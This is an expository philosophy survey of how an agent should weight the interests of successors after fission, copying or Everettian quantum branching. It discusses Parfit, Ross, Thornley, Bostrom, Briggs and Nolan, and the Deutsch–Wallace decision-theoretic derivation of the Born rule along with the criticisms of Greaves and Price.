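To prefer the coin for its fairness, an agent would have to reject one of the other conditions in McCarthy and colleagues' theorem as well as expected utility theory. The rules allowed by the theorem, they show, can violate all the axioms of expected utility theory and still be indifferent to both equal chances and equal results. Some of these rules rank certain outcomes just as an egalitarian would. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that some judgments that look egalitarian may really express an attitude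 towards risk in a single life.

Copies who do not know which they are may already have something like a fair chance. If the agent gives the day to A outright, each copy can still think on waking that she is equally likely to be A or B, and tossing a coin would not improve her prospects. This will not satisfy someone who thinks fairness requires a real lottery because, as Adlam points out, no physical process assigns a person to one body or the other, so B never had a chance of being A in the way a ticket holder has a chance of winning.

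## Reasons for giving one successor more weight after a split

Harsanyi's premises do not determine the weights, so an agent who wants to count A and B unequally needs some difference between them that matters to her. The original lever is a poor test of such differences because an agent who favours A will pull it anyway. Suppose the lever is reversed, so that A would lose 4 and B would gain 6. If A's weight is 1 and B's is v, pulling it is worth 6v − 4, so she should pull only if v is above 2/3.

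### The original body

A wakes in the body that went to sleep, while B is a replica with a new body. Otsuka (2017), in *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming*, holds that a person can rationally anticipate the experiences of someone who results from her fission, but not those of a replica. On this view, an agent who cared only about experiences she could rationally anticipate would give B no weight, and would not pull the reversed lever even if B stood to gain 6,000.

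She might still care about B the way parents care about their children, without expecting to have B's experiences. If that concern gives B a weight of 0.5, B's gain counts as 3 against a loss of 4, so pulling is worth 3 − 4 = −1. She doesn't pull, but she would if B's gain were larger than 8.

It is hard to say exactly what A has that B lacks. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, recounts a case of Arnold Zuboff's in which two identical brains lie at opposite ends of an operating table and receive the same sensory input. Surgeons swap a small part of one for the matching part of the other, and repeat this until all the matter has changed places. An agent who favours her original matter must gradually shift her concern from one brain to the other, weighing them equally at the halfway point. If she instead favours the brain that stayed in place and kept working, she ends up favouring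 one that contains none of her original matter. B's brain contains none of it either, so she must explain why a brain keeps its claim on her concern when its matter is replaced slowly but not when it is replaced suddenly.

She could answer that this is how she thinks of survival. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (Briggs and Nolan 2015) describes two societies invented by David Braddon-Mitchell and Caroline West. The Somataphiles regard teletransportation as a kind of death, and the Teletransporters regard it as a quick way to travel. Braddon-Mitchell and West argue that such attitudes and practices partly determine what counts as the same person. If they are right, a Somataphile can give B no weight, a Teletransporter can weigh A and B equally, and neither is mistaken. But then neither can justify her concern by the facts about survival, since her concern helps to create those facts.

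### Memories and character

Philosophers who explain personal identity in psychological terms distinguish psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics* (Noonan, 2023) describes connectedness as the causal links between a person's earlier and later mental states, such as the link between an experience and a later memory of it. Continuity requires only overlapping chains of connectedness. A woman of eighty who remembers nothing from when she was ten can still be continuous with her ten-year-old self, because she remembers being forty and at forty she remembered being ten.

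Connectedness comes in degrees, which makes it a natural basis for weights. Parfit (1976) argues that what matters in survival, unlike identity, can hold to a greater or lesser degree and can link one person to several successors. In *Is personal identity what matters?* (2007), he also argues that special concern rests on connectedness and continuity. If so, branching does not remove the reason for that concern. *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* (Thornley 2024) quotes a similar rule for self-interest from Nils Holtug, in which a person adds up the appropriately discounted benefits to everyone suitably continuous with her.

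A and B normally wake equally connected to the original. But suppose a fault in the duplication leaves B with only 60% of the original's memories and traits. If her weight is 0.6, pulling the reversed lever is worth 0.6 × 6 − 4 = −0.4, and the agent should not pull it. If B has 70% and a weight of 0.7, pulling is worth 0.2, and the agent should pull.

The passage of time could lower a successor's weight, just as faulty copying could. David Lewis imagined a Methuselah who lives for 969 years and whose memories, ambitions and character change completely every 137 years. Suppose an agent changes at that rate, and the weight she gives a later self falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the 137 years. If A must lose 4 now so that B can gain 6 in fifty years, B's gain counts for about 3.8, which is too little to justify A's loss. If B gained the 6 in forty years, it would count for about 4.2, which is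 enough. If both payoffs arrive at the same time and both copies change at the same rate, their weights fall equally and the choice stays the same.

Pain is the hardest case for the proposal to weight successors by their connectedness to the original agent. Suppose the agent learns that someone will torture her successor B tomorrow, and then that the torturer will first erase most of B's memories. The proposal implies that the second piece of news should comfort her, and that if the erasure is thorough enough, she should prefer ten years of torture for B to a week of it for her other successor, A. Few people would feel comforted. One could reply that their discomfort is ordinary sympathy, which they would also feel for a stranger, but then the agent has a reason to weigh B's pain that does not depend on connectedness.

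### Whether an exact duplicate adds anything

If an agent cared about the amount of experience in the world, she would need to know whether a second brain in the same state as the first adds more experience. Bostrom calls the thesis that it does *Duplication*, and the thesis that both brains would underlie a single experience *Unification*. He sets aside whether there would be one person or two.

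Bostrom argues that the dispute affects what we should do, though a physicalist might dismiss it as verbal because everyone agrees that there are two brains. Someone might be deciding, for example, whether to copy a brain that is in severe pain. On Unification, the copy adds no pain, so making it is not wrong on hedonistic grounds. Unification also implies that torturing a person would be harmless if the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere.

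Physicists think the universe may well be infinite. If so, chance processes will produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. If Unification were true, we could then never cause a new pain or pleasure, and Bostrom takes this as a reason to reject it. In 2008, a mailing list contributor who signed himself Bruno called the argument wishful thinking. He thought ethics could survive even if all experiences occur, because some histories would still be relatively rare and others common.

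The argument is also a problem for Bostrom's side. If every brain state occurs infinitely often, there is already an infinite amount of pain, and one more instance leaves the total infinite. A defender of Duplication can say that we have added a pain, but she can't use the total to explain why that is bad. She needs another way to compare infinite populations.

Bostrom's argument from evidence against Unification is harder to answer. Suppose the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 K. In a universe large enough to contain every experience, some observers will still measure 3.1 K. We can trust our reading of 2.7 K because far more observers get that result than 3.1 K. But Unification counts each exact experience once, however many brains have it, so misleading readings would be about as common as accurate ones.

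Bostrom adds that, if Unification is true, someone's brain could start producing experience at 10:32 one evening, when it first enters a state with no match anywhere, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a state that some distant brain has already been in.

Zuboff defends Unification with the operating table case. If you start as the brain on the left, you don't cross to the other side at any point during the swaps, yet at the end you are there. He concludes that you were on both sides all along, and ultimately that all conscious life belongs to one person. Bostrom answers that there are two streams of experience throughout, one for each brain, whether we say the brains changed places or exchanged their matter.

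A more moderate opponent can accept that there are two experiences but deny that the second adds value. Armstrong took something like this view of a hundred copies who share one pleasant experience. This view is easier to accept for pleasure than for pain, since few people who agreed that a second brain was suffering would dismiss its suffering because another brain's was identical.

The dispute could change the price of Beauty's coupon. Suppose her two wakings on tails are physically identical, including her enjoyment of her winnings. If she adds welfare and accepts Unification, the two gains of 1 − x count as one, and her price falls from 67 pence to 50. If a fly buzzes past on Tuesday, the experiences differ and the price returns to 67 pence. It is odd that such a small difference should change the price by 17 pence, though someone who discounts repetition gradually could avoid the jump.

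Neither thesis favours A over B. Under Duplication each brain has a full experience of its own, and under Unification they share one equally.

### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom describes how one copy could have less experience than another. He imagines a conscious mind running on a computer made of copper wire. Engineers split every wire lengthwise with insulation, which leaves two computers, each of which would carry on independently if the other received different input. If the engineers insulate the components one at a time, parts of the experience are duplicated before the whole is.

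Another sequence of cases starts with a perfectly reliable computer. In each later case the components are more random, until their output has nothing to do with their input. For example, a component that should output 1 only when it receives two 1s might do so correctly 99% of the time. In any of these cases, there could be a run in which every component happens to do what a reliable one would have done. Such a run produces a mind if the components are perfectly reliable, but only looks like one if they are completely random. Bostrom thinks it implausible that the experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability. He suggests that the cases in between can produce a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85 of one, which has the same experience as a whole mind but a smaller quantity of it.

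If B were a simulation with 0.6 of an experience, a gain that felt like 6 would count for 3.6, and the agent should not pull the reversed lever. Unlike a preference for one's original body, this discount could appeal to an impartial observer, who could count each unit of experience equally and still give B less weight.

But then it is doubtful that the discount is a weight. If B has only 0.6 of an experience, her payoff is arguably already 3.6, and an agent who also multiplied it by 0.6 would discount it twice. On that reading, B's welfare matters as much as A's, and the discount only reflects how much welfare B has.

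B could not detect the difference either. Red would look as bright to her and pain would feel as bad, because Bostrom's fractions change only the quantity of an experience. He says there is less pain in the same sense that there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do. He also mentions the possibility that in the intermediate cases it is indeterminate whether the program runs at all. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats as open questions whether consciousness comes in degrees and how those degrees would affect the value of an experience.

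### Ease of description

Another proposal weights each observer by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the laws of physics and then the observer's location. If that program is k bits long, the observer's weight is 2⁻ᵏ, so each extra bit halves it. Wei Dai and Hal Finney developed a version of this idea known as UDASSA. The weights usually serve as probabilities of being each observer, but an agent could also use them to weight welfare.

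The proposal is most attractive when simply adding up the copies' welfare doesn't work. In an infinite universe, that sum may be infinite whatever the agent does. If the first copy's address takes one bit, the second's two, and so on, their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The weighted sum is then finite as long as the payoffs are bounded.

Weighting copies by the number of bits needed to locate them also avoids a jump in Bostrom's wire case. On Duplication, splitting the wires doubles the amount of experience. Suppose instead that locating the original computer takes k bits, and that after the split one more bit is needed to specify which half. Each half then has a weight of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, and their total weight is 2⁻ᵏ, the same as before the split. An agent who uses these weights will treat a symmetrical split much as an averaging agent would.

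A and B could have very unequal weights. If A's room is easy to specify and B's is one of a thousand identical storage units, B's address may be ten bits longer than A's. Her weight is then 1/1024 of A's, and her gain of 6 counts for less than 0.006. This is hard to accept as a view about whose welfare matters, since being hard to locate does not make B less happy.

The length of a description also depends on the programming language. One language might have a short name for A's room and another a short name for B's. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths can differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever is being described. But even a limit of ten bits would let the ratio of the weights change by a factor of about a million, because one copy's address could become ten bits longer while the other's became ten bits shorter. An agent therefore has no reason to prefer one language's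 weights unless it has a reason to prefer that language.

### When both successors have an equal claim

None of these considerations favors one successor if the two match in every respect. Suppose surgeons move each half of a person's brain into its own new body. The two halves work equally well, so both successors have the same memories, the same share of the original brain and the same amount of experience. Presumably a self-interested person should care about both equally, but it is less clear how caring about them relates to self-interest.

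According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, people ordinarily think they are justified in having special concern for a future person only if they will be that person. If surgeons transplant one half of a patient's brain and destroy the other, many philosophers would say that she survives. If they transplant both halves into different bodies, she can't be identical to both of the resulting people, and neither has a better claim to be her. A standard response is that a person survives as a successor only if no other successor has an equally good claim, so the patient doesn't survive the double transplant.

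Parfit argues, in Noonan's reconstruction, that being identical to a successor cannot matter much. A patient facing fission could ensure her survival by having one half of her brain destroyed, but it would be irrational to think she gained anything by doing so. Parfit concludes that people fundamentally want successors who are continuous with them and whose lives go well, and that a person's own continued existence matters only derivatively.

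Lewis and Denis Robinson hold the *multiple occupancy* view, on which two people were present all along. These two people shared one body before the operation, like two roads that run together for a stretch, and separated afterwards. On this view, fission is not a kind of death, because nobody ceases to exist.

In *Divided We Fall* (2014), Jacob Ross argues that neither this account nor any other reconciles fission with ordinary ethical thinking. Noonan presents Ross's cases in order to answer them. In the simplest case, a man who has only ever experienced torture can choose between Single Torture, in which surgeons keep the left half of his brain and replace the right, and Double Torture, in which he divides into Lefty and Righty.

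| Option | Years of torture after the operation | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Torture | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Double Torture | Lefty 10, Righty 9 | 19 | 9.5 |

Ross thinks the man clearly has no important reason to prefer Double Torture, and Noonan agrees. Multiple occupancy is consistent with this judgment, because the person in Single Torture would be no better off in Double Torture, which merely adds someone else with a terrible life.

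Ross then adds a coin toss. In the stochastic version of Single Torture, the coin decides which half of the brain the surgeons keep, and the survivor suffers for ten years either way. In the stochastic version of Double Torture, it decides whether Lefty suffers for ten years and Righty for nine, or the reverse. The man, whom Ross calls Clive, can expect ten years of torture if he chooses the single option. If he chooses the double option, each person he might turn out to be can expect 9.5 years. A self-interested Clive therefore seems to have a reason to divide, although dividing results in almost twice as much torture in total.

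Noonan replies that on the multiple occupancy view, nobody can expect 9.5 years of suffering. If Clive chooses the second option, two people are already there before the operation, and neither can single himself out with the word "I". Each can think only that one of *us* will suffer for ten years and the other for nine, and both know this for certain. Since neither can single himself out, neither can ask whether he will be the one who suffers for ten years.

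This is a good reply if self-interest requires thoughts about "me", but it is less convincing if a person can have an interest that he can't yet express. Before the toss, an onlooker could say that whoever ends up with the left half of the brain has an even chance of nine or ten years. That person has the same prospects even if he can't refer to himself.

Ross's puzzle also depends on how an agent combines her successors' welfare. An agent who adds their welfare compares −10 with −19 and refuses to divide, with or without the coin. An agent who gives each successor half her concern compares −10 with −9.5 and agrees to divide. If this is a mistake, an averaging agent makes the same one when she would create ten more copies in agony because their agony would be slightly milder.

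Ross's other main argument concerns preferences after the split. In one world, surgeons keep only the right half of a man's brain, and he suffers for ten years. In another, they divide him into Lefty, who suffers for nine years, and Righty, who suffers for ten. Ross says that Lefty has no self-interested reason to prefer the second world, because it only adds nine years of torture. Noonan replies that Lefty can truly say that if the surgeons had kept only the right half, he would have been the one survivor and suffered for ten years. On Noonan's view, God might have no reason to prefer the second world, but a self-interested Lefty does, because he suffers for one year less in it.

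Lefty's preference relies on a weight tied to "me". If Noonan is right, the patient could not use that weight before the operation and so could not share the preference, but Lefty acquires it as soon as he can think about himself separately. *Personal identity and the irrelevance of self-interest* goes further and argues, from cases in which identity seems to break down, that it is not rational to give one's self-interest special weight at all.

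### A hundred people in one body

Multiple occupancy creates a problem for agents who add up everyone's welfare. Briggs and Nolan imagine six people sharing a cherry pie. A sixth of the pie gives a person 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. One of the six announces that doctors will divide her into a hundred people next week. If all hundred already share her body, they all enjoy everything she eats.

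Sharing the pie equally gives 105 people 32 units each, or 3,360 in total. Giving it all to her yields 100 × 63 = 6,300. The average also rises, from 32 to 60. (Briggs and Nolan give lower averages, but the same ranking.) The other five should therefore get none, even if she will have digested and forgotten the pie long before the doctors divide her. In effect, her present payoff has a weight of 100 because she will be divided next week.

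Briggs and Nolan compare a person who will divide to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more from every resource than anyone else that utilitarians must give it everything. The problem is worse if the person divides repeatedly. Suppose Anna divides after one minute, her successors divide half a minute later, and the divisions continue, with each interval half as long as the last. After two minutes there are infinitely many successors. If all of them were present from the start, then on most ways of adding up welfare, a trivial pleasure for Anna could justify any amount of misery for two ordinary people.

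In another case, a patient near the end of a happy life has a week left. A machine could divide her, but each pass leaves the successors in worse pain. Suppose her life so far is worth 100 units, and the pain of the first pass would reduce each successor's life to 55. Because each successor's life includes the happy years they shared, the total rises to 110. If a second pass leaves four people with 30 each, the total is 120. Maximizing the total would oblige the doctor to continue, even though every successor would have been better off if the patient had never divided.

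The natural fix is to count stages of people. Before the split, there is one stage in the body at each moment, so the pie-eater and the patient's happy years each count once. An agent who counts this way can still give each successor full weight after the split. Briggs and Nolan point out that this approach also has a problem. A life that begins in misery and ends in contentment seems better than the same life in reverse, as the philosopher David Velleman argued, but the two contain equally good stages. One might reply that a stage's value depends partly on what comes before and after it.

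Lewis counts people who share a body at a given time as one person at that time, which gives the same answer for the pie. Briggs and Nolan object that someone who wants to make the world better wants to make it better overall, and a rule for counting people at one moment does not tell her how to do that.

### Treating one successor as "extra"

Thornley uses fission to argue against *person-affecting views* in population ethics. These views treat the welfare of "extra" people, such as future people or people whose existence depends on our choice, differently from that of others. They typically imply that, other things equal, nobody has to create an extra person, however happy that person would be. On "hard" views, it is wrong to harm others to create extra happy people, while on "soft" views doing so may be permissible but is never required.

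In his main cases, Anna can live out her life undivided, or surgeons can split her brain between two successors, Lefty and Righty. The numbers show the welfare in Anna's life before any split and in each successor's life after it. The last two columns show total welfare with each successor counted at half weight and at full weight.

| Option | Anna | Lefty | Righty | Half weights | Full weights |
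|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Split | 80 | – | – | 80 | 80 |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 | 170 | 270 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 110 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 130 |

If both Lefty and Righty are extra, a hard view requires No Split over Split A because Anna's life would be worth 80 in No Split and only 70 in Split A. But Anna has every connection to Lefty and Righty that could matter in survival. Thornley concludes that Split A is better for her, so a view that forbids it can hardly be called person-affecting.

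If only one successor is extra, there has to be a reason for choosing that one. Thornley sees no good reason to pick Lefty or Righty when the halves of the brain are equivalent and the successors start out alike. There is more room to favour one successor in the lever case, because A has the original body and B does not. An agent who thought bodily continuity mattered could call B extra and give her no weight. The agent would still have to defend that view of bodies, since calling B extra does not support it.

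Thornley argues against half weights, which look like a fair compromise and could express the idea that each successor is half-extra, or that one of them is extra but it is indeterminate which. If only Lefty existed in Split B, Anna would have 10 followed by 90, which is better for her than the 80 she has in No Split. Adding Righty, whose life is also good, should not make things worse for her, so Split B is better for her than No Split. Split C is better than Split B, since it is more equal and has a higher total and average. Split C is therefore also better for Anna than No Split, but with half weights it comes to only 70, against 80 for No Split.

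Someone could object to the step that adds Righty, on the grounds that Anna has a fixed amount of concern to divide among her successors. If only Lefty exists, he gets all of it and the value is 10 + 90 = 100. If Righty exists too, each gets half and the value falls to 60. But then Anna should be willing to bribe the surgeon to drop half of her brain, which Parfit thought irrational. Thornley also gives a case with negative numbers. Suppose only Lefty will exist, at −100, and Anna can bring Righty into existence at −10, but doing so would lower Lefty to −180. The average would rise from −100 to −95, so an agent with a fixed amount of concern should do it, even though the total suffering would nearly double.

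Multiple occupancy does not easily solve this problem. In its usual form, there is only one person if Anna never splits, so Righty cannot complain that Split B leaves him worse off than No Split. One could revise the view so that Lefty and Righty share Anna's life even if she never splits. But if that life would be worth −100, splitting immediately into two lives worth −99 each would be better for both of them, and suffering would again almost double for no gain.

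The remaining answer is that neither successor is extra and both count fully. This fits the judgement that Split C is better for Anna, but it also implies that having more happy successors can outweigh a lower quality of life. A view that adds non-extra welfare would require dividing someone at the start of her life into 1,001 people whose lives are worth 0.1 each, rather than letting her live a wonderful life worth 100. Thornley calls such a result Repugnant Fission, after Parfit's argument that total utilitarians must prefer an enormous population with lives barely worth living to a smaller, very happy one.

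Long-term gambles raise the same problem. Suppose people reproduced by splitting, and the future could contain 10¹⁷ wonderful seventy-year stretches of life. Today's eight billion people could make their own wonderful lives barely worth living in return for a slightly higher chance of that future. Thornley puts the chance at which they must make this trade at roughly 0.0000008. Dividing eight billion by 10¹⁷ gives a tenth of that, which makes the demand even more extreme.

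A defender of full weights can answer that these are not really sacrifices, because the people who bear the losses are connected to those who benefit. This does little to reassure Thornley when the losses are so large and the chance of any benefit in return is so low. He thinks the connection may even make Repugnant Fission worse. In Parfit's original case, many of the people with mediocre lives would otherwise never have existed, but in Repugnant Fission each of them is continuous with someone who could have had a wonderful life.

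## Whether rationality alone can fix the weights

Harsanyi's premises don't fix the weights, and two reasonable agents could consider the same facts about bodies and memories and still weigh A and B differently. Some philosophers of physics think this freedom disappears for one kind of splitting. In Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement happens, each to a different successor of the person measuring. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace argue that a rational agent who accepts this must weight each successor by a quantity that physicists can calculate.

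### Branch weight and the Born rule

Quantum mechanics describes a system, such as an atom, by its quantum state. Physicists can write this state as a sum of components, one for each possible result of a measurement, each multiplied by a number called its amplitude. According to the *Born rule*, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. Adlam and Barandes (2026) point out in *Against Many Worlds* that experiments have confirmed the rule's predictions, in some cases to 13 decimal places.

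Some particles, for example, have a property called spin, which is either up or down when measured. If the amplitudes are √(2/3) for up and √(1/3) for down, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, uses an experiment with two slits to explain why the amplitudes cannot just record our ignorance of whether the particle was up or down all along. Atoms pass through the slits and hit a screen. If each atom went through one slit or the other, its chance of hitting a given spot would be the sum of its chances by the two routes. Suppose the amplitude at that spot is 0.1 for each route. The sum would then be 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, but the actual chance is (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.04. If one of the amplitudes is −0.1 instead, they cancel and no atoms hit that spot.

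In Everett's account, no component of the quantum state vanishes after a measurement, whereas in many textbook accounts all but one do. When an agent measures the particle, the state comes to include one component in which she sees up and another in which she sees down. A process called decoherence almost entirely stops these components from affecting each other, and each then behaves like an ordinary world. Such components are called branches, and a branch's weight is the square of the size of its amplitude. In the example, the successor who sees up has a weight of 2/3 and the one who sees down has 1/3.

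Both results happen, so it is hard to see what 2/3 could be the probability of. The weights add up to 1, but Adlam and Barandes observe that this is not enough to make them probabilities, because the distribution of mass in an object can follow the same mathematical rules.

### What an Everettian agent chooses between

Deutsch proposed in 1999 that decision theory could give the weights their meaning. Wallace argued in *Everettian Rationality* that Deutsch's proof essentially succeeds if one assumes Everett's interpretation. Wallace (2009) then gave a more rigorous version in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, and concluded that a rational agent who knows that a result has weight p must act as if it had probability p.

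The agent in the proof accepts Everett's view and knows the quantum state of her branch. She chooses between acts, each of which consists of preparing a system, measuring it and paying out according to the result. These steps are all physical, so Wallace represents a whole act by a single transformation of the quantum state. A successor's reward is what she receives.

Some of the axioms concern which acts are available. The agent can give all her successors any reward she likes, and she can divide her branch into several, with any positive weights that add up to 1. She can also erase the record of how a reward came about, for example by throwing away the particle without noting the result. Another axiom says that slight variations on an available act are also available.

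The other axioms require her preferences to form an ordering, so that if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. They also require *diachronic consistency*, which means that if each of her successors would prefer one way of continuing after an act to another, she must prefer the act followed by the continuations they prefer to the act followed by the alternatives. Wallace argues that acting takes time, so an agent in constant conflict with her later selves could not carry out a plan.

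The remaining axioms are more specific to quantum branching. The agent ignores microscopic differences that don't affect anything she cares about. *Branching indifference* means that she does not mind whether a branch divides, as long as her successors' rewards stay the same. *State supervenience* means that her preferences between acts depend only on the physical state in which each act leaves her branch, regardless of how the acts are described. Finally, her preferences must be continuous, so a sufficiently small change to two acts cannot reverse her preference between them.

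Wallace defends branching indifference on practical grounds. Branching happens at least trillions of times a second, and nobody can control it or count the branches, so nobody could act on a preference about how much branching occurs.

### From equal weights to unequal ones

The proof begins with a measurement that has two results, up and down, each with a weight of 1/2. The agent can arrange to win a prize on up or the same prize on down. Whichever she chooses, her successors can later erase the record of the measurement. They do not care about the record, so they are indifferent to erasing it, and by diachronic consistency she is too.

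After the erasure, both acts leave the same quantum state, with two branches of weight 1/2, one with a prize and one without. By state supervenience, the agent must be indifferent between the two acts with erasure, and therefore between the original acts. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, this step would fail, because the prize would have a different weight under each act.

Wallace handles unequal weights by dividing the heavier branch. Suppose one act gives a prize on a result of weight 2/3, while another has three results of weight 1/3 and gives the prize on two of them. After the first act, the successor with the prize can make another measurement that splits her branch into two equal branches, both with the prize. This leaves three branches of weight 1/3, two of which contain the prize, just as under the second act. The successor does not mind the extra split, so the agent does not either,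 and by the symmetry argument the agent is indifferent between the two acts. By similar reasoning, any two acts that give each reward the same total weight are equally good.

The last stage assigns each reward a utility. Let the best of three rewards have utility 1 and the worst utility 0. The middle reward has utility u if having it in every branch is as good as having the best reward on branches of total weight u and the worst on the rest. The agent can then replace the middle reward in any branch with a suitable mixture of the best and the worst without making the act better or worse. This reduces every act to a total weight on the best reward, and she must prefer the act with the larger total. That total equals the sum of the branch weights, each multiplied by the utility of the reward in that branch.

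The theorem settles a choice like the lever when it is applied to successors in different branches. Suppose welfare and utility coincide, and one successor would gain 6 in a branch of weight 1/3 while the other would lose 4 in a branch of weight 2/3. The gamble is worth 2 − 8/3 = −2/3, so the agent must refuse it. If the weights were swapped, it would be worth 4 − 4/3 = 8/3, and she would have to accept.

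*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) reworks the proof, finds some problems in it and suggests corrections. But most of the controversy is about whether rationality requires the proof's axioms.

### Weights as degrees of care

If every result is certain to happen, the agent seems to have nothing to be uncertain about. Wallace and the philosopher Simon Saunders had suggested that she should still feel uncertain about which successor she will become. Greaves (2003) rejects this in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*. Before a spin measurement, Alice knows that one successor will see up and another down. If she asks which of them she will be, she wrongly assumes that there will be only one. Greaves notes that the same argument applies to a patient whose brain will be divided between two bodies.

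Greaves instead interprets the weights as a *caring measure*, which represents how much the agent cares about each successor. Like Parfit, she bases concern for the future on psychological and causal links. Every successor has such links to the agent, so the agent should care about them all. This does not determine how the agent should balance their interests, and Greaves takes the Deutsch–Wallace argument as an attempt to determine that.

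In Greaves's example, an agent who hates olives must decide whether to sign a form before a spin measurement. If she signs, someone will force-feed olives to the successor who sees up and give chocolate to the one who sees down. If she does not sign, neither gets anything. Suppose chocolate is worth 1, nothing 0 and olives −1. If the chocolate branch has weight d, signing is worth d − (1 − d) = 2d − 1, so she should sign when d is more than 1/2. On Greaves's reading, she signs because she cares more about the successor who gets the chocolate, not because she thinks she is more likely to be that successor.

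On this reading, the argument implies that the agent must combine her successors' payoffs by multiplying each by the weight of its branch and adding the results, at least if payoffs are measured as utilities.

### Why not count every branch equally?

Wallace argues that giving each of N branches a weight of 1/N brings an agent into conflict with her own successors, though the rule may seem fairer because all the branches are equally real. Suppose she makes a measurement with two results and receives a reward worth r on one of them. One of the two branches contains the reward, so the rule values the act at r/2. Now suppose the successor with the reward makes a second measurement, which also has two results but does not affect her reward. Two of the three branches now contain the reward, so the value rises to 2r/3. The agent therefore wants her successor to make a measurement that the successor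 has no reason to make.

A more basic difficulty is that there is no definite number of branches to count. Greaves explains that decoherence separates branches only approximately, that one can divide them more or less finely, and that branching is continuous. A small change to the boundaries can greatly change the number of branches with a given result but hardly affects their total weight.

Equal counting still has defenders, including Dizadji-Bahmani in *In Defence of Branch Counting in an Everettian Multiverse*. *One world versus many* (2009) proposes weighting successors by what they remember instead of counting branches. The paper argues that it would be consistent to give a weight of 1/6 to each successor who remembers two experiments in a row and 1/3 to each who remembers only one. These weights would add up to 1 if, for example, the first experiment had three results and a second,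 with two results, followed one of them. The second experiment then divides a weight of 1/3 without increasing it, so Wallace's calculation does not refute the rule. Everettians can object that nobody can count all the possible mental states of an agent's successors. The paper replies that the vagueness would then come from their theory of mind, not from the branches.

Another approach changes what one counts. In *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability*, Saunders calls the old rule "an aberration" and proposes counting the microscopic states that correspond to each result. *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) similarly defends a rule whose ratios agree with the Born rule. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) objects that Saunders's rule gives equal probabilities to branches of equal amplitude, and that the core postulates of quantum mechanics do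 not imply this. The rule produces the right numbers, but someone who asked why amplitude should matter to her could also ask why she should count equal amplitudes equally.

### A legless twin and seven children

Huw Price thinks a weighted sum is the wrong model for choices that affect many successors. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), he describes a swimmer who loses his right leg to a shark. Surgeons offer to make a reversed copy of his left leg and attach it. There is a small risk that he will die or end up with no legs, but it seems rational to accept.

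The swimmer then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, remove the copy's good leg and attach it to him. The copy will wake up legless in another ward, where the staff will show him the consent form. The swimmer is now much less happy about the operation. Price says he would still be uncomfortable if he were certain to be the one with two legs, or if the other ward were in a branch of very low weight.

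A weighted sum can recommend the operation. Suppose the successor with two legs gains 10 and has a weight of 0.99, while the legless one loses 500 and has a weight of 0.01. The sum is 9.9 − 5 = 4.9. Price thinks an agent could reasonably refuse to let any successor fall below some baseline just to benefit the others. The same agent might play a lottery that leaves most of her successors slightly worse off and makes one of them rich, because it seems less objectionable for a few successors to do much better than the rest than for a few to do much worse.

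Wallace replies that an agent with these concerns can change her utility function. If she counts the loss of both legs as −5,000, the operation is worth 9.9 − 50 = −40.1 and she will refuse it. But if the legless successor's weight were 0.001, the operation would be worth 9.99 − 5 = 4.99 and she would accept. An agent who would refuse no matter how low the weight violates continuity. Wallace thinks the physical case for continuity is very strong, but he adds that the proof needs it mainly to exclude infinite utilities. If an agent could assign the legless life an infinitely negative utility, a version of the Born rule could accommodate her refusal.

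Price's other case is harder to handle this way. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the last. The second will distributes $600 more and leaves no child worse off, yet Price says many people would think it worse because it is unjust. If each child's payoff rises with the amount they receive, any weighted sum with positive weights is higher under the second will, so this judgement also conflicts with the Pareto principle that Harsanyi relied on. The judgement is easier to reject than the one about the swimmer, since the seventh child loses nothing except equality with the others.

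Suppose the seven children are successors in different branches. If the seventh remembers that the others received more, the agent could count $1,000 received unfairly as a worse reward than $1,000 received fairly. Wallace allows something similar for a student who prefers physics to history but likes the idea of studying each in a different branch. The student may value history more when a random process has chosen it.

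This solution is unavailable if the successors have no record of how the money was divided. If six of them could each collect the extra $100 after the split, one who declined it out of fairness to the seventh would violate state supervenience, because her preference would depend on what happens in another branch. If she wanted the money, she would disagree with the agent who preferred equal shares, which would violate diachronic consistency. So Wallace's axioms exclude a concern for fairness between branches unless something within the branches records the unfairness.

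### Why should a low weight matter?

Price also asks why an agent should care less about a successor because his branch has a low weight. In the original version of the shark case, where the surgeons copy only the leg, the swimmer can ignore the possible legless man because he is confident that no such man will exist. In Everett's world, the legless man will certainly exist, and his pain will be real. Price says Greaves needs a measure that affects choices in the same way as confidence that someone will not exist, but is compatible with certainty that he will.

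Greaves had already suggested that low-weight successors are just as real as the others, though there is "less of them". She thinks concern for branch weight may be as basic as ordinary self-interest. If personal identity over time consists only of causal and psychological links, a person may be unable to say why those links should matter to her, but she still has reason to look after her future. Price cannot see why concern for someone's welfare should depend on how much that person exists, and not simply on whether he is real. He adds that a rule against deliberately harming one person for another's benefit does not depend on how many people one harms, so it is unclear why it should depend on how much of a person there is.

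Wallace points out that conventional probability has a similar gap. Most philosophers who believe in objective probabilities postulate that a rational agent's credences should match the objective probabilities she knows. Price, however, regards probability as a guide for people who must act without knowing what will happen. On his view, probability needs no further link to action, but an Everettian who knows that every result will happen has no use for such a guide.

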